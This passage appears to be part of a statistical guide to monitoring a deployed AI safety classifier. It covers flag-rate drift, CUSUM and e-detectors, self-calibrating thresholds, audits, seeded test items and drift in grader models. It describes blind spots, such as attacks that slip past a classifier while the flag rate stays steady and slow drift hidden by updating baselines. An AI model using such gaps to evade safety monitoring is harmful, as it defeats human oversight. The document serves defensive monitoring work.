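β is the chance of missing the drift, which is 20% at 80% power. The analyst reports drift when S reaches ln((1 − β)/α), which is 2.77 for a one-sided 5% test, and accepts the budget when S falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), which is −1.56. While S is between these values, the analyst keeps counting. At 100,000 requests, for example, the analyst would report drift with 125 flags or more and accept the budget with 101 or fewer.

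Wald's approximation for the average length of the test divides the average final score by the average gain per unit of traffic. If the true rate is 0.12%, the test ends at the upper line 80% of the time and at the lower line 20% of the time, so the average final score is 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56 = 1.91. Every 1,000 requests, which would contain one flag on average at the budgeted rate, add an average of 1.2 × 0.1823 − 0.2 = 0.0188 to the score. Dividing gives an average length of about 101 expected flags, or 101,000 requests. The same calculation for other true rates gives the following averages.

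| True flag rate | Average expected flags (m) before a verdict | One-sided fixed sample (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10% (on budget) | 76 | 165 |
| 0.11% | 119 | 165 |
| 0.12% | 101 | 165 |
| 0.15% | 38 | 165 |

The sequential test therefore saves more than a third of the traffic in the running example, and over half when nothing has changed.

These figures are approximate because the last flag usually carries the score slightly past the upper line, which adds two or three expected flags to the average at 0.12%. They are also averages, so a single run can last well beyond 165.

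Wald's test suits a check with a clear start, such as the first days after an update. The test ends once the analyst accepts that the flag rate matches the budget, so it can't detect a rise that begins the next day.

### CUSUM

The CUSUM procedure, short for cumulative sum, handles a change that may begin at any time. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give its update rule as

M_n = L_n · max(M_{n−1}, 1),

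where L_n is the probability of the nth observation at the changed rate divided by its probability at the original rate. In the running example, a flag multiplies M by 1.2 and an unflagged request multiplies it by 0.9998. The operator raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold.

The "max" makes the procedure suitable for continuous monitoring by raising M to 1 before each update if it has fallen below 1. Otherwise, M would shrink towards zero during a quiet period, and a later rise in the flag rate would take longer to detect. An operator who has only hourly or daily totals can use the Poisson version, which multiplies M by 1.2^x · e^(−0.2m) after each period, where x is the number of flags and m is the number the budget implies.

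Operators can judge such a procedure by its average run length and its detection delay. The average run length is the average amount of traffic before a false alarm if the rate never changes. The detection delay is the amount of traffic between a real change and the alarm. Shin and colleagues note that when the operator knows the rates before and after the change, no other procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay.

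The next table applies the standard approximations to the running example, assuming independent requests and an M of 1 when the rate rises.

| Average run length (requests) | Threshold for M | Average delay for a 20% rise (requests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 20 | 113,000 |
| 10 million | 170 | 224,000 |
| 100 million | 1,700 | 345,000 |
| 1 billion | 17,000 | 467,000 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 120,000 requests to the delay, so an operator with plenty of traffic can use a very high threshold without a long delay. At ten million requests a day, the last row corresponds to one false alarm in 100 days and a delay of just over an hour.

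A smaller service with 207,000 requests a week could choose the second row, which gives one false alarm in about 48 weeks. The service would then detect a 20% rise in about eight days and a doubling in about one day. The weekly 5% test raises a false alarm every 20 weeks on average and can't detect a doubling before the week ends.

The CUSUM is slow to detect changes much smaller than the one the operator designed it for. With these settings, M tends to grow only if the true rate is at least 9.7% above budget. A 10% rise takes about 700,000 requests to detect, or more than three weeks for the smaller service. To detect a fall, the operator runs a second CUSUM in which each flag multiplies M by 0.8. Running both produces about twice as many false alarms as running one.

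A monitor with an average run length of one year has about a 63% chance of raising a false alarm within the first year, because the time to the first false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution.

### Guarantees that hold at every moment

Some operators may want to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for instance if an alarm triggers an automatic rollback. Shin and colleagues build on a tool called an e-process, which works like the winnings from a bet against the budget. The bettor starts with one unit. Each flag multiplies the stake by 1.2 and each unflagged request multiplies it by 0.9998. If the budget holds, the bet is fair, since

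0.001 × 1.2 + 0.999 × 0.9998 ≈ 1.

The winnings from a fair or unfavourable bet have at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α, a result called Ville's inequality. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if they check after every request, stop early or continue past the planned end. This property is called anytime validity.

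A confidence sequence puts the same guarantee in the form of a range. It gives an interval for the flag rate after each request, and there is a 95% chance that every one of these intervals contains the true rate. With ordinary 95% intervals, that chance applies to each interval separately, so over a long period at least one will probably miss the true rate.

The intervals have to be wider to achieve this. For roughly normal data, a standard construction extends about 3.0 standard errors either side of the estimate at the sample size it is tuned for, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. If the true rate is 20% above the budget, an analyst needs about 390,000 requests instead of 207,000 to have an 80% chance of excluding the budget in a single look at that sample size.

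Anytime validity also slows detection when the change comes late. If the rate is 20% above budget from the start, the bet reaches 20 units after about 160,000 requests on average. If the rate stays at budget for the first million requests, the bet typically shrinks to about one fifty-millionth of a unit. A 20% rise would then take about 1.1 million more requests to detect.

One remedy is to start new bets at regular intervals and divide the original unit among them. Shin and colleagues show that the chance of any false alarm then stays below α, but the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Suppose the operator starts a bet every day and stakes 1/(k(k + 1)) of the unit on day k, so the stakes sum to one unit. Detecting a 20% rise would take about 520,000 requests if the rise began on day 30, 790,000 if it began after a year, and just over a million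 if it began after ten years.

### E-detectors

The delay stops growing if every new bet gets a full unit, but the operator can then no longer limit the probability of ever having a false alarm. The operator starts a new bet with every observation and adds up all the winnings, a total that Shin and colleagues call an e-detector. If nothing has changed, the expected total after n observations is at most n. An alarm set to go off when the total reaches 1/α therefore has an average run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm, of at least 1/α.

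Taking the largest bet instead of the total gives a CUSUM. The same threshold is valid for the CUSUM but can be much higher than necessary. For an average run length of ten million requests, the general guarantee requires a threshold of ten million, and a 20% rise takes about 808,000 requests to detect. The earlier table has a threshold of 170 and a delay of 224,000 requests because it assumes that the operator knows how the counts vary. When the threshold is 1/α, Shin and colleagues recommend the total because it reaches the threshold no later than the largest bet does.

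The general guarantee needs fewer assumptions. If the budget is a ceiling, the bet is fair or unfavourable at any flag rate up to 0.1%, even if the rate changes from one request to the next. But the rate must stay within that ceiling for each request given everything that came before it. Clustered flags break this condition, and bets on single requests then give too many false alarms.

The operator can reduce this problem by betting on whole sessions. If a session has c requests and x flags, the winnings are multiplied by

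1 + λ(x − c · p0),

where λ is a small positive number chosen before the session. The bet is fair or unfavourable as long as the expected number of flags in the session, given earlier sessions, is no higher than the budget implies. Clusters within a session no longer matter.

The operator also doesn't need to know the size of the change in advance, because an average of several e-detectors, each designed for a different rise, is still an e-detector. *Sequential change-point detection*, a 2022 review, explains that the number of detectors needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between the unchanged and changed rates. With five equally weighted detectors, the one designed for the actual rise has to reach at most five times the original threshold, which adds at most about 86,000 requests to the delay in detecting a 20% rise.

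An e-detector can also ignore changes too small to matter. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this on the scores of a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. They treat an average margin of −1 point or worse as unchanged and look for an improvement to more than +1. An operator could accept any flag rate up to 5% above budget and look for a rise to 20% above budget. Accepting the extra 5% would increase the detection delay by about 80% at the same threshold, because the two rates are closer together.

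### What happened on safety classifiers

The formulas assume the operator knows how flags vary when nothing is wrong. Two 2026 studies instead set alarm thresholds by replaying unchanged traffic. They monitored classifiers' scores or estimated errors, not flag rates, but they show how false alarms arise in practice.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares recent scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The benchmark had 800 cells, one for each combination of four classifiers, five types of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, most of them harmful. Leong set each classifier's alarm threshold from the highest KS values on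 50 unchanged streams.

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 cells, but only 694 (86.8%) counted as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm came before the change, or the monitor also raised one on a paired stream with no change. Valid detections had an average delay of about 40 prompts with a window of 100. This task is far easier than the running example because the source of the traffic changed completely.

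On unchanged streams, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across classifiers. These rates are not independent estimates, because the calibration and control streams shared prompts. Leong also tested a method that runs 50 overlapping bets at a time. With the same settings for all four classifiers, it raised false alarms on 0–1% of 200 unchanged streams per classifier. However, Leong drew those streams from the same 500 scores that formed the reference. The method also has no proven guarantee over long periods, because its threshold accounts for only 50 bets and a new one starts at every step. It missed more shifts than the KS monitor did. On the classifier Llama Guard, with 20% of traffic coming from the changed source after a short ramp, it detected 13% of shifts, compared with 97% for the KS monitor.

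CUSUM did better than the KS monitor on small, lasting changes. In a simulation where 12% of the traffic changed, CUSUM detected every shift, after 88 steps on average, while the KS monitor detected 55%, after 1,421 steps. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated scores were simpler than real ones and the two methods had slightly different false-alarm rates.

Harmless variety in the traffic caused more trouble. When Leong replaced the original harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture brought it down to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

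*Regime-Conditional Verification* reports a test that allows for uncertainty in the reference rate. The test counts events in which a small model estimates, from the classifier's internal state, that the verdict on an item may be wrong. The researchers estimated the normal rate of these events from the first 2,000 items and then ran a CUSUM-type test. They set its sensitivity so that evidence of a change would tend to build up only if the event rate exceeded almost all plausible values of the normal rate.

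The alarm threshold was chosen by simulating 4,000 streams of 19,000 items, using many plausible values of the normal rate. A threshold was acceptable if no more than 30% of those values led to a false alarm. On 90 streams with no drift, the monitor raised 14 false alarms (15.6%), within the 30% allowance. All 90 were resampled from one composed stream, so the result is weak evidence of how the false alarm rate would vary across different traffic.

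The monitor also detected all 100 simulated drifts, in which the share of items from a new harm category rose steadily from zero to 30%. The first alarm came at a median share of 11.5%, about 7,300 items into the stream. The KS monitor in the same study raised no false alarms on the 90 streams and detected all 100 drifts slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%.

A false-alarm rate per stream is hard to interpret without the length of the stream. If false alarms arrive at a steady pace, a 15.6% chance of at least one in 19,000 items means an average of one every 112,000 items or so. A service with ten million requests a day would get about 90 false alarms a day, so it would need a much higher threshold.

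### When the reference rate is wrong

A sequential test can keep raising false alarms if its reference rate is slightly too low. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, a rival monitor tracked the share of low-confidence items, which was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in the live traffic, although the researchers had introduced no drift. This is a relative increase of about 20%, the same as in the running example. At the 30% allowance, the monitor raised a false alarm on all 90 streams.

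At a stricter setting, with a 5% allowance, the monitor raised false alarms on 87 streams when the researchers treated the estimated rate as exact, and on eight when they accounted for its uncertainty.

Leong measured how estimating the reference average affects the false-alarm rate of an anytime-valid betting test. On simulated streams of 500 scores, the rate was at most 0.8% with the true average, 1.0–4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores, and 0.2–2.2% with one estimated from 2,000. These rates are all below the nominal 5%, but the streams were short. If the reference average is wrong, the bet is no longer fair, and a false alarm becomes more likely the longer monitoring continues.

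A test against a declared budget avoids this problem because the budget has no sampling error. The problem does affect a test for changes since launch, because the operator has to estimate the baseline from a sample.

### Baselines that update themselves

For long deployments with harmless drift, Leong recommends a reference window that moves forward in time. This reduces alarms about normal changes, but it can also hide harmful drift.

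Suppose the flag rate starts at its budget and rises by 1% a week, and each week the operator compares it with the average of the previous four. The rate is always about 2.5% above that average, which is too little to detect with 207,000 requests a week, even though the rate is 68% above budget after a year. If the operator compares it with the fixed budget instead, the weekly test has about an 80% chance of detecting the rise after 19 weeks, when the rate is 20% above budget.

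*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses a similar problem in monitors that adjust their own thresholds. Such a monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds its threshold. Each alarm moves the threshold up by η(1 − α), and each score without an alarm moves it down by ηα, where η sets the speed of adjustment and α is the target alarm rate. A classifier that adjusts its threshold to meet a flag-rate budget works the same way, with flags in place of alarms and p0 in place of α.

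Adding up these movements shows that, over any period,

excess flags = (final threshold − initial threshold)/η.

If all scores suddenly rise by δ and stay there, the threshold eventually rises by the same amount, so the change produces only about δ/η extra flags, however long it lasts. For example, with normally distributed scores, a budget of 0.1% and an η of 0.05 standard deviations, a rise of one standard deviation produces about 20 extra flags before the rate returns to 0.1%. With a fixed threshold, the flag rate would jump to about 1.8% and stay there.

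A slow rise is even harder to detect. If scores rise by a constant amount c per observation, the flag rate is above target by c/η, no matter how far the scores have moved. Atarmla simulated this with a target of 10%. A sudden rise of four standard deviations pushed the alarm rate to 26% before it returned to target, while a gradual rise of eight standard deviations never pushed it above 14%.

The usual tests also work poorly for such a monitor, because its adjustments keep the alarm rate steadier than independent sampling would. Over windows of 3,200 observations, the binomial formula overstated the rate's normal variation about fivefold. In another simulation with windows of 800, a slow drift raised the alarm rate by 1.2 percentage points. A test with correctly calculated limits detected the drift in all 40 runs, and one based on the binomial formula detected it in none.

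Some of this loss is unavoidable for any monitor that must tolerate drift. Suppose an operator accepts harmless changes of up to 1% a week in either direction. If a fault raises the flag rate by 2% a week while harmless changes lower it by 1%, the rate rises by about 1% a week. Atarmla proves that no test limited to a false-alarm rate of α for every tolerated drift can detect such a fault with probability above α, however much data it has.

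*Regime-Conditional Verification* reports five sequences of drift and repair. After each successful repair, the researchers added the harm category that had caused the drift to the reference traffic, then introduced a new one. In two of the sequences, a new category eventually raised no alarm. By then, material from earlier categories made up 54% of the reference traffic in one sequence and 43% in the other.

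A declared budget doesn't absorb slow drift the way an automatic baseline can, because it changes only when the operator announces a new one. But harmless changes in traffic can also cause alarms, which the operator has to investigate or resolve by declaring a new budget. The operator should compare each new budget with the original as well as the previous one, since a series of small updates can hide the same drift.

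The classifier's threshold must also stay fixed between announced changes. If it adjusts automatically to keep the flag rate at 0.1%, the rate will match the budget almost regardless of how the traffic changes. In that case, the operator should record the threshold and test it for drift from its launch value.

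## Does a steady flag rate mean the classifier still works?

A steady flag rate is weak evidence that a classifier still catches harmful requests. When misuse is rare, most flags fall on harmless requests, so the classifier can miss half the misuse it used to catch while the flag rate barely moves. To measure detection, the operator needs traffic or test items known to be harmful or harmless.

### What the flag rate is made of

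The flag rate on all traffic is

p = π · r + (1 − π) · f.

As before, π is the prevalence, r is the flag rate on harmful requests (the detection rate, or recall), and f is the flag rate on harmless ones (the false-positive rate). The first term covers correct flags and the second covers mistaken ones.

Suppose the prevalence is 0.01%, the detection rate 90% and the false-positive rate 0.05%. Ten million requests then include 1,000 harmful ones, of which the classifier flags 900. It also flags about 5,000 harmless requests, so the flag rate is 0.059%. If the detection rate halves to 45%, the classifier loses 450 correct flags and the flag rate falls to 0.0545%, a relative drop of about 8%. Detecting that drop with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test takes about 2.2 million requests, according to the sample-size formula.

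A service with ten million requests a day handles that many in just over five hours. But if its flag rate normally varies by 15% from week to week, the operator would need about 30 weeks of data after the change, even if they knew the long-run rate exactly.

The drop is small because of the classifier's precision, the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 900 out of 5,900, or about 15%. If only the detection rate changes, then

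relative change in flag rate = precision × relative change in detection rate.

If the classifier caught half as many harmful requests, its flag rate would therefore fall by 7.6%. If it caught none, it would still produce 85% of its usual flags.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use the same decomposition in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* for a language model that labels content at Pinterest. They point out that if prevalence and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of the items the model labels as violations are mistakes.

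An operator who knew the prevalence and the false-positive rate could work backwards from the flag rate:

r = [p − (1 − π) · f]/π.

A small error in f causes a large error in the estimated detection rate. If the true false-positive rate is 0.05% but the operator believes it is 0.055%, the formula gives a detection rate of 40% instead of 90%.

### Changes that cancel out

The next table shows what several changes would do to ten million requests.

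| Change | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Flag rate | Harmful requests missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 900 | 5,000 | 0.0590% | 100 |
| Detection halves | 450 | 5,000 | 0.0545% | 550 |
| Detection halves, false-positive rate rises by 9% | 450 | 5,450 | 0.0590% | 550 |
| Detection halves, prevalence doubles | 900 | 5,000 | 0.0590% | 1,100 |
| Detection stops entirely | 0 | 5,000 | 0.0500% | 1,000 |
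| New product with harmless but sensitive traffic | 900 | 6,190 | 0.0709% | 100 |

In the fourth row, attackers have found a way past the classifier and more of them are trying it. The number of missed requests rises elevenfold, but the flag rate stays the same, so no amount of traffic would reveal the change.

The last row shows the opposite problem. The operator launches a study tool for pharmacy students, which accounts for 1.25% of requests, and the classifier flags 1% of the tool's harmless traffic. The overall flag rate rises by 20%, which would breach a budget set at the old rate. The classifier catches as many harmful requests as before, although the extra flags still burden users and reviewers.

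If the budget is a ceiling, a loss of detection can't breach it at all, because it can only lower the flag rate.

### Auditing what the classifier flagged

Reviewers can label a sample of flagged requests and calculate the precision. In the example, halving the detection rate lowers precision from 15.3% to 8.3%. If the operator knows the original precision accurately, about 180 labelled flags are enough to detect that fall, whereas detecting the same change from the flag rate takes 2.2 million requests.

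But the audit can't identify the cause. Flagged traffic contains only the harmful requests that the classifier caught, so the audit can't separate r from the product π · r. If prevalence had halved instead, the flag rate and precision would have fallen by the same amounts, even though the classifier still worked as well as before. If prevalence doubles while detection halves, neither figure changes.

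A classifier can also have high precision and still miss most harmful posts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that reviewers judged 83.7% of the posts labelled by the social network's moderation service to be harmful. In a random sample of all Bluesky posts, however, the service had labelled only 22.2% of the harmful ones.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same problem with an example from economics, in which a language model marks job postings as remote. A researcher who read only the marked postings would find the model almost always right, but would not see the remote jobs it missed, which are the errors that distort the analysis.

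### Why random audits find so few misses

Harmful requests that the classifier misses are rare in the unflagged traffic. When it detects 90% of harmful requests, one unflagged request in 100,000 is harmful. A reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged requests then has about a 1% chance of finding a miss, and only about a 5% chance if detection halves to 45%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, the operator would need to label about 300,000 unflagged requests at 90% detection, or 54,000 at 45%.

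A clean audit therefore can't rule out a low detection rate. If reviewers read 5,000 random unflagged requests and find nothing harmful, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 0.06%. Ten million requests could then include 6,000 misses. If the classifier correctly flagged 900 requests, it would have caught only 13% of the harmful ones.

To detect the halving with 80% power, an exact test needs about 100,000 labelled requests, and it must assume that prevalence has stayed the same. An operator who wants to estimate the detection rate itself can use a formula from Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*. With N random labels, the variance of the estimate is approximately

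r(1 − r)/(N · π).

Estimating a 90% detection rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 138 harmful requests. If 0.01% of requests are harmful, finding that many means labeling about 1.4 million requests.

Using a language model as the grader makes such numbers more affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that it cut labelling costs more than tenfold compared with human review. But the grader's mistakes matter much more at this prevalence. A grader that wrongly calls 0.1% of harmless requests harmful would report about 100 false misses for every real one. People would have to check each reported miss, which is feasible because 100,000 labels would produce only about 100. They would not see the harmful requests that the grader overlooked.

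### Seeded test items

An operator can avoid the search by sending the classifier requests already known to be harmful. Because every request is harmful, the sample can be small. If a classifier normally detects 90% of such requests, nine are enough to detect a fall to 45%. The analyst reports a fall if the classifier misses four or more. This happens less than 1% of the time if the detection rate is still 90%, and 83% of the time if it has fallen to 45%.

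Smaller changes take more items to detect. A fall of one-fifth, from 90% to 72%, takes 35 items, and a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 340.

| Check | Needed to detect a fall from 90% to 45% | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rate | 2.2 million requests, no labels | Prevalence and false-positive rate unchanged |
| Audit of flagged traffic | 180 labels | Prevalence and false-positive rate unchanged |
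| Random audit of unflagged traffic | 100,000 labels | Prevalence unchanged |
| Seeded items | 9 items | Items resemble real misuse |

The last assumption is demanding because real attackers change their methods, and a test set written last year may contain only attacks that the classifier already handles. If engineers also use the test items to improve the classifier, its score on them will rise faster than its detection of real misuse. Rerunning a fixed test set won't reveal a new kind of attack in the traffic, but it is still a good way to find changes in the classifier itself, since a deterministic classifier that hasn't changed must give the same verdicts.

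Seeded items can also test whether the classifier is running at all, if they follow the same route as real requests. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for almost a year. A daily test item on those platforms would probably have exposed the failure within days, because a working classifier that detects 90% of test items has only a one in 1,000 chance of missing three in a row.

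The operator has to leave the seeded test items out of the flag count. For the customer group that expects five flags a month, nine of these items would add about eight flags.

### Sampling by score

Reviewers need fewer labels to detect a change if they concentrate on unflagged requests that the classifier scored as risky. Suppose 80% of the misses are in the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged traffic. One request in 1,250 in that group is then a miss, compared with one in 100,000 overall. If the group still contains 80% of the misses after detection halves, about 1,250 labels from it are enough to detect the change.

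To estimate the total number of misses, the operator must also sample the other 99% of requests and weight each label by the number of requests it represents. Suppose there are ten million requests and reviewers label 1,000 from each group. Each miss they find in the high-scoring group then represents about 100 misses, while each one in the low-scoring group represents about 9,900. If reviewers have found one miss in the high-scoring group, finding one in the low-scoring group raises the estimated total from about 100 to about 10,000. The estimate is correct on average but can be far off in any one sample.

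Pinterest's system draws items with a probability based on their number of views and a risk score. A small minimum weight means low-scoring items can still be drawn. Dobi and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on the score makes the weights uneven and reduces the effective sample size.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divided the data into groups and sampled uncertain items more heavily within each one. They measured efficiency as the squared error of random sampling divided by that of their method. On a set of handwritten digits, efficiency was about 9 with 100 labels, so random sampling would have needed roughly 900 labels for the same precision. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score without the groups had an efficiency of 0.92, slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined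 method reached 1.65.

In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 items from each of ten score groups reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

These gains may not carry over to a safety classifier. The lowest error rate in Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's datasets was 0.44%, more than 400 times the miss rate in the example. Score-based sampling also works worst when the classifier fails badly. If a new attack gets very low scores, the misses fall in the score range that reviewers sample least. Using scores from a separate model reduces this risk, as long as the attack doesn't get low scores from that model too.

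### How long detection takes when labels are scarce

A monitor that relies on labels also has to wait for them. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studies a monitor that sees every input for free but can buy labels for only a share b of them while nothing is wrong. It should raise an alarm when the model's error rate exceeds a tolerated level τ. If the error rate rises to q, and the monitor chooses what to label only from its past labels, the worst-case average delay is at least about

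ln A / h + 1/b,

where h = q · ln(q/τ) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − τ)).

The probability of a false alarm within the first m requests may not exceed m/A. The first term is the time needed to collect evidence, even if the monitor labels every request once there are signs of a problem. The closer q is to τ, the smaller h becomes and the longer this takes. The second term is the wait for the next label. If a monitor labels every hundredth request and the error rate rises just after a label, the next 99 requests provide no evidence of the change.

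Monitoring unlabelled inputs can remove most of the wait if the harmful change also alters the inputs. The monitor starts labelling heavily when it detects unusual inputs, but raises an alarm based only on the labels. Cao proves that in one such setting this saves at least about 1/b requests.

Cao tested the idea on US census data, using a model trained in California to predict income. Average inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts. However, the model's error rate fell from 17.1% in California to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. An alarm based only on inputs would have responded the same way to both places.

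The table gives the average delay, in requests, for a switch from Californian to South Dakotan data, with A set at one million. The theoretical minimum comes from the formula above and is approximate.

| Share labelled when nothing is wrong | Minimum using past labels only | Monitor using past labels only | Monitor triggered by inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 920 | 4,260 | 1,156 |
| 0.5% | 1,020 | 6,800 | 1,225 |
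| 0.2% | 1,320 | 16,706 | 1,293 |

The input-triggered monitor saved far more than 1/b because the other monitor was well above the theoretical minimum. Cao leaves open whether any monitor can reach that minimum. The input-triggered monitor's advantage doesn't depend on comparison with one poor design, since even the best of three alternatives took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as it did across this task and a second one on travel times.

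Monitoring the inputs doesn't help when the error rate changes but the inputs don't. Cao simulated this by switching some outcomes from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct, which raised the error rate to about 27% without altering the inputs. With 0.2% of requests labelled, the input-triggered monitor failed to raise an alarm within 200,000 requests in 458 of 500 runs. The label-only monitor raised an alarm in every run, after about 19,000 requests on average. A hybrid of the two raised an alarm in 496 runs but took about 42,000 requests.

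Harmless changes also trigger heavy labeling. After the switch to Washington, DC, the input-triggered monitor collected more than 99.7% of all labels, because its budget applied only to traffic that looked like California's. A variant that updated its reference after confirming that the change was harmless cut this to about 2%.

For a safety classifier, a new style of attack might show up in the inputs, while a faulty update would change the verdicts on the same inputs, so an operator would want both kinds of trigger. On a large service, the wait for the next label is short. If 1,000 of ten million daily requests are randomly labeled, 1/b is 10,000 requests, or less than two minutes of traffic. Collecting the evidence takes much longer because misses are so rare. If the tolerated miss rate is one in 100,000 and the actual rate rises to 5.5 in 100,000, as in the worked example, the evidence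 term is about 283,000 labels when A is one million labels. At 1,000 labels a day, collecting them would take more than nine months.

### Replacing some of the labels

Some monitors use a second model to estimate where the first one is wrong. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) calibrate an error estimator on labelled data, then count how often it predicts a large error in production. Their estimators predicted the size of errors poorly, but the most accurate ones still picked out about 90% of the large errors, and the least accurate about 40%.

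The method has the same weakness as the flag rate. Its false-alarm guarantee holds only if mistaken predictions of large errors are no more common in production than in the calibration data, and the operator can't check this without labels. In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, the share of predictions that were mistaken was below 20% in calibration. In production it was almost always below 25% but sometimes reached 40%.

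A safer approach is to keep some human labels and use them to correct the second model's estimate. A simulation in GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring*, part of a Python library's documentation, combined model judgements on batches of 160 items with human labels on 40 items in each batch. This detected drift faster and more reliably than the 40 labels alone. But the simulated error rate was 30%, so every batch contained plenty of errors to estimate from.

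### When the grader drifts

Audits that use a language model as the grader can also drift. Suppose a new version of the grader recognises all the harmful requests that the classifier caught, but only half of those that the classifier missed. The estimated detection rate then rises from 90% to about 95%, although the classifier is no better.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell drift in the monitored system from drift in the automated judge. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items, called anchors, which serve as seeded items for the judge instead of the classifier. The current judge keeps re-scoring them. Changes in the system can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels moves, the judge must have changed.

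One sequential test monitors the system's scores and another monitors the anchors. If both raise an alarm, Li's rule attributes the drift to the judge unless the anchor alarm comes more than a set number of items after the system alarm. The rule allows this delay because a harsher judge also lowers the system's scores and may trigger the system alarm first.

Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries, using 200 anchors and re-scoring one for every five items in the stream. Each stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. The median delays, in items, were as follows.

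| Change in the judge | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version, slightly more lenient | 498 | 555 |
| Same model with a stricter prompt | 370 | 205 |
| Large artificial shift | 120 | 140 |

The anchor test detected the new version in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Another comparison in the paper gives 97% for the chatbot answers, perhaps because it excludes alarms before the change. When it used 50 anchors and re-scored one every 20 items, the test detected the new version only 7% of the time. The stricter prompt was a harder test of attribution because it lowered the system's scores. With an allowance of 300 items, Li's rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and made no errors on summaries.

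Humans need to label 200 items only once. The running cost was about 64% of the cost of having the expensive judge score everything. A cheaper setting reduced this to 21% but missed most real declines in the system. Even the 64% setting detected a decline in one category of chatbot answers in only 41 of 60 runs.

Anchors would be less effective for a grader that looks for rare misses. If the grader's false-positive rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, an audit of 100,000 unflagged requests would report about 100 more false misses, but 200 harmless anchors would produce an average of 0.4 false positives instead of 0.2. The operator can partly offset this by choosing anchors close to the line between harmful and harmless, where a change in the grader is most likely to alter a verdict. Pinterest draws its checks on the labelling model from the same sampling scheme as the main measurement, and experts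 review the items that contributed most to each alert.

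## What may be concluded when no deviation is found?

If a test finds no significant deviation, the flag count is consistent with the declared budget. It may be just as consistent with a rate 20% above budget, so the result does not show that the rate is within budget. The more power the test has to detect a deviation of a given size, the stronger the evidence that there is no deviation that large. To claim that the rate is close to the budget, an operator needs a different test, one that passes only if the data rule out a large deviation.

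### How much a quiet test lowers the chance of drift

Suppose there is a 30% chance, before any test, that the flag rate has risen by 20%, and that otherwise the budget holds. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate stays quiet 95% of the time if the budget holds. If the rate has risen, it stays quiet with a probability of one minus its power. Bayes' rule then gives

P(drift | quiet) = 0.3 · (1 − power) / [0.3 · (1 − power) + 0.7 · 0.95].

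Suppose the prior probability of drift is 30% and the test uses a 5% significance level. If the test finds no deviation, the probability that the flag rate has drifted anyway is 0.24/0.905, or about 27%, with 20% power. With 90% power, it is 0.03/0.695, or about 4%. The next table also gives the number of requests a two-sided test needs for each level of power, calculated from the sample-size formula with a budget of 0.1%.

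| Power against a 20% rise | Requests | Chance of drift after a quiet test | Chance of drift after an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 27,000 | 27% | 63% |
| 50% | 96,000 | 18% | 81% |
| 80% | 207,000 | 8% | 87% |
| 90% | 283,000 | 4% | 89% |

Someone who hears only that a check found nothing can't tell whether it was like the check in the first row or the last. A check like the one in the first row is unlikely to detect drift, so finding nothing gives false assurance. An alarm from the same weak check is still worth investigating, because it doubles the probability that drift has occurred.

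Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76–85% of psychology articles that discuss a nonsignificant finding treat it as showing no effect, while only 4–8% mention that the study may have missed a real effect. Their count of misinterpretations includes softer wording, such as calling two groups "similar", which some earlier surveys had accepted. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. Of these, 59 based the claim on failing to find a significant difference.

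The reassurance also applies only to drift of the stated size. A sample of 283,000 requests has 90% power against a 20% rise in the flag rate but about 40% against a 10% rise. If the suspected drift is a 10% rise, finding no deviation lowers the probability of drift from 30% to only 21%.

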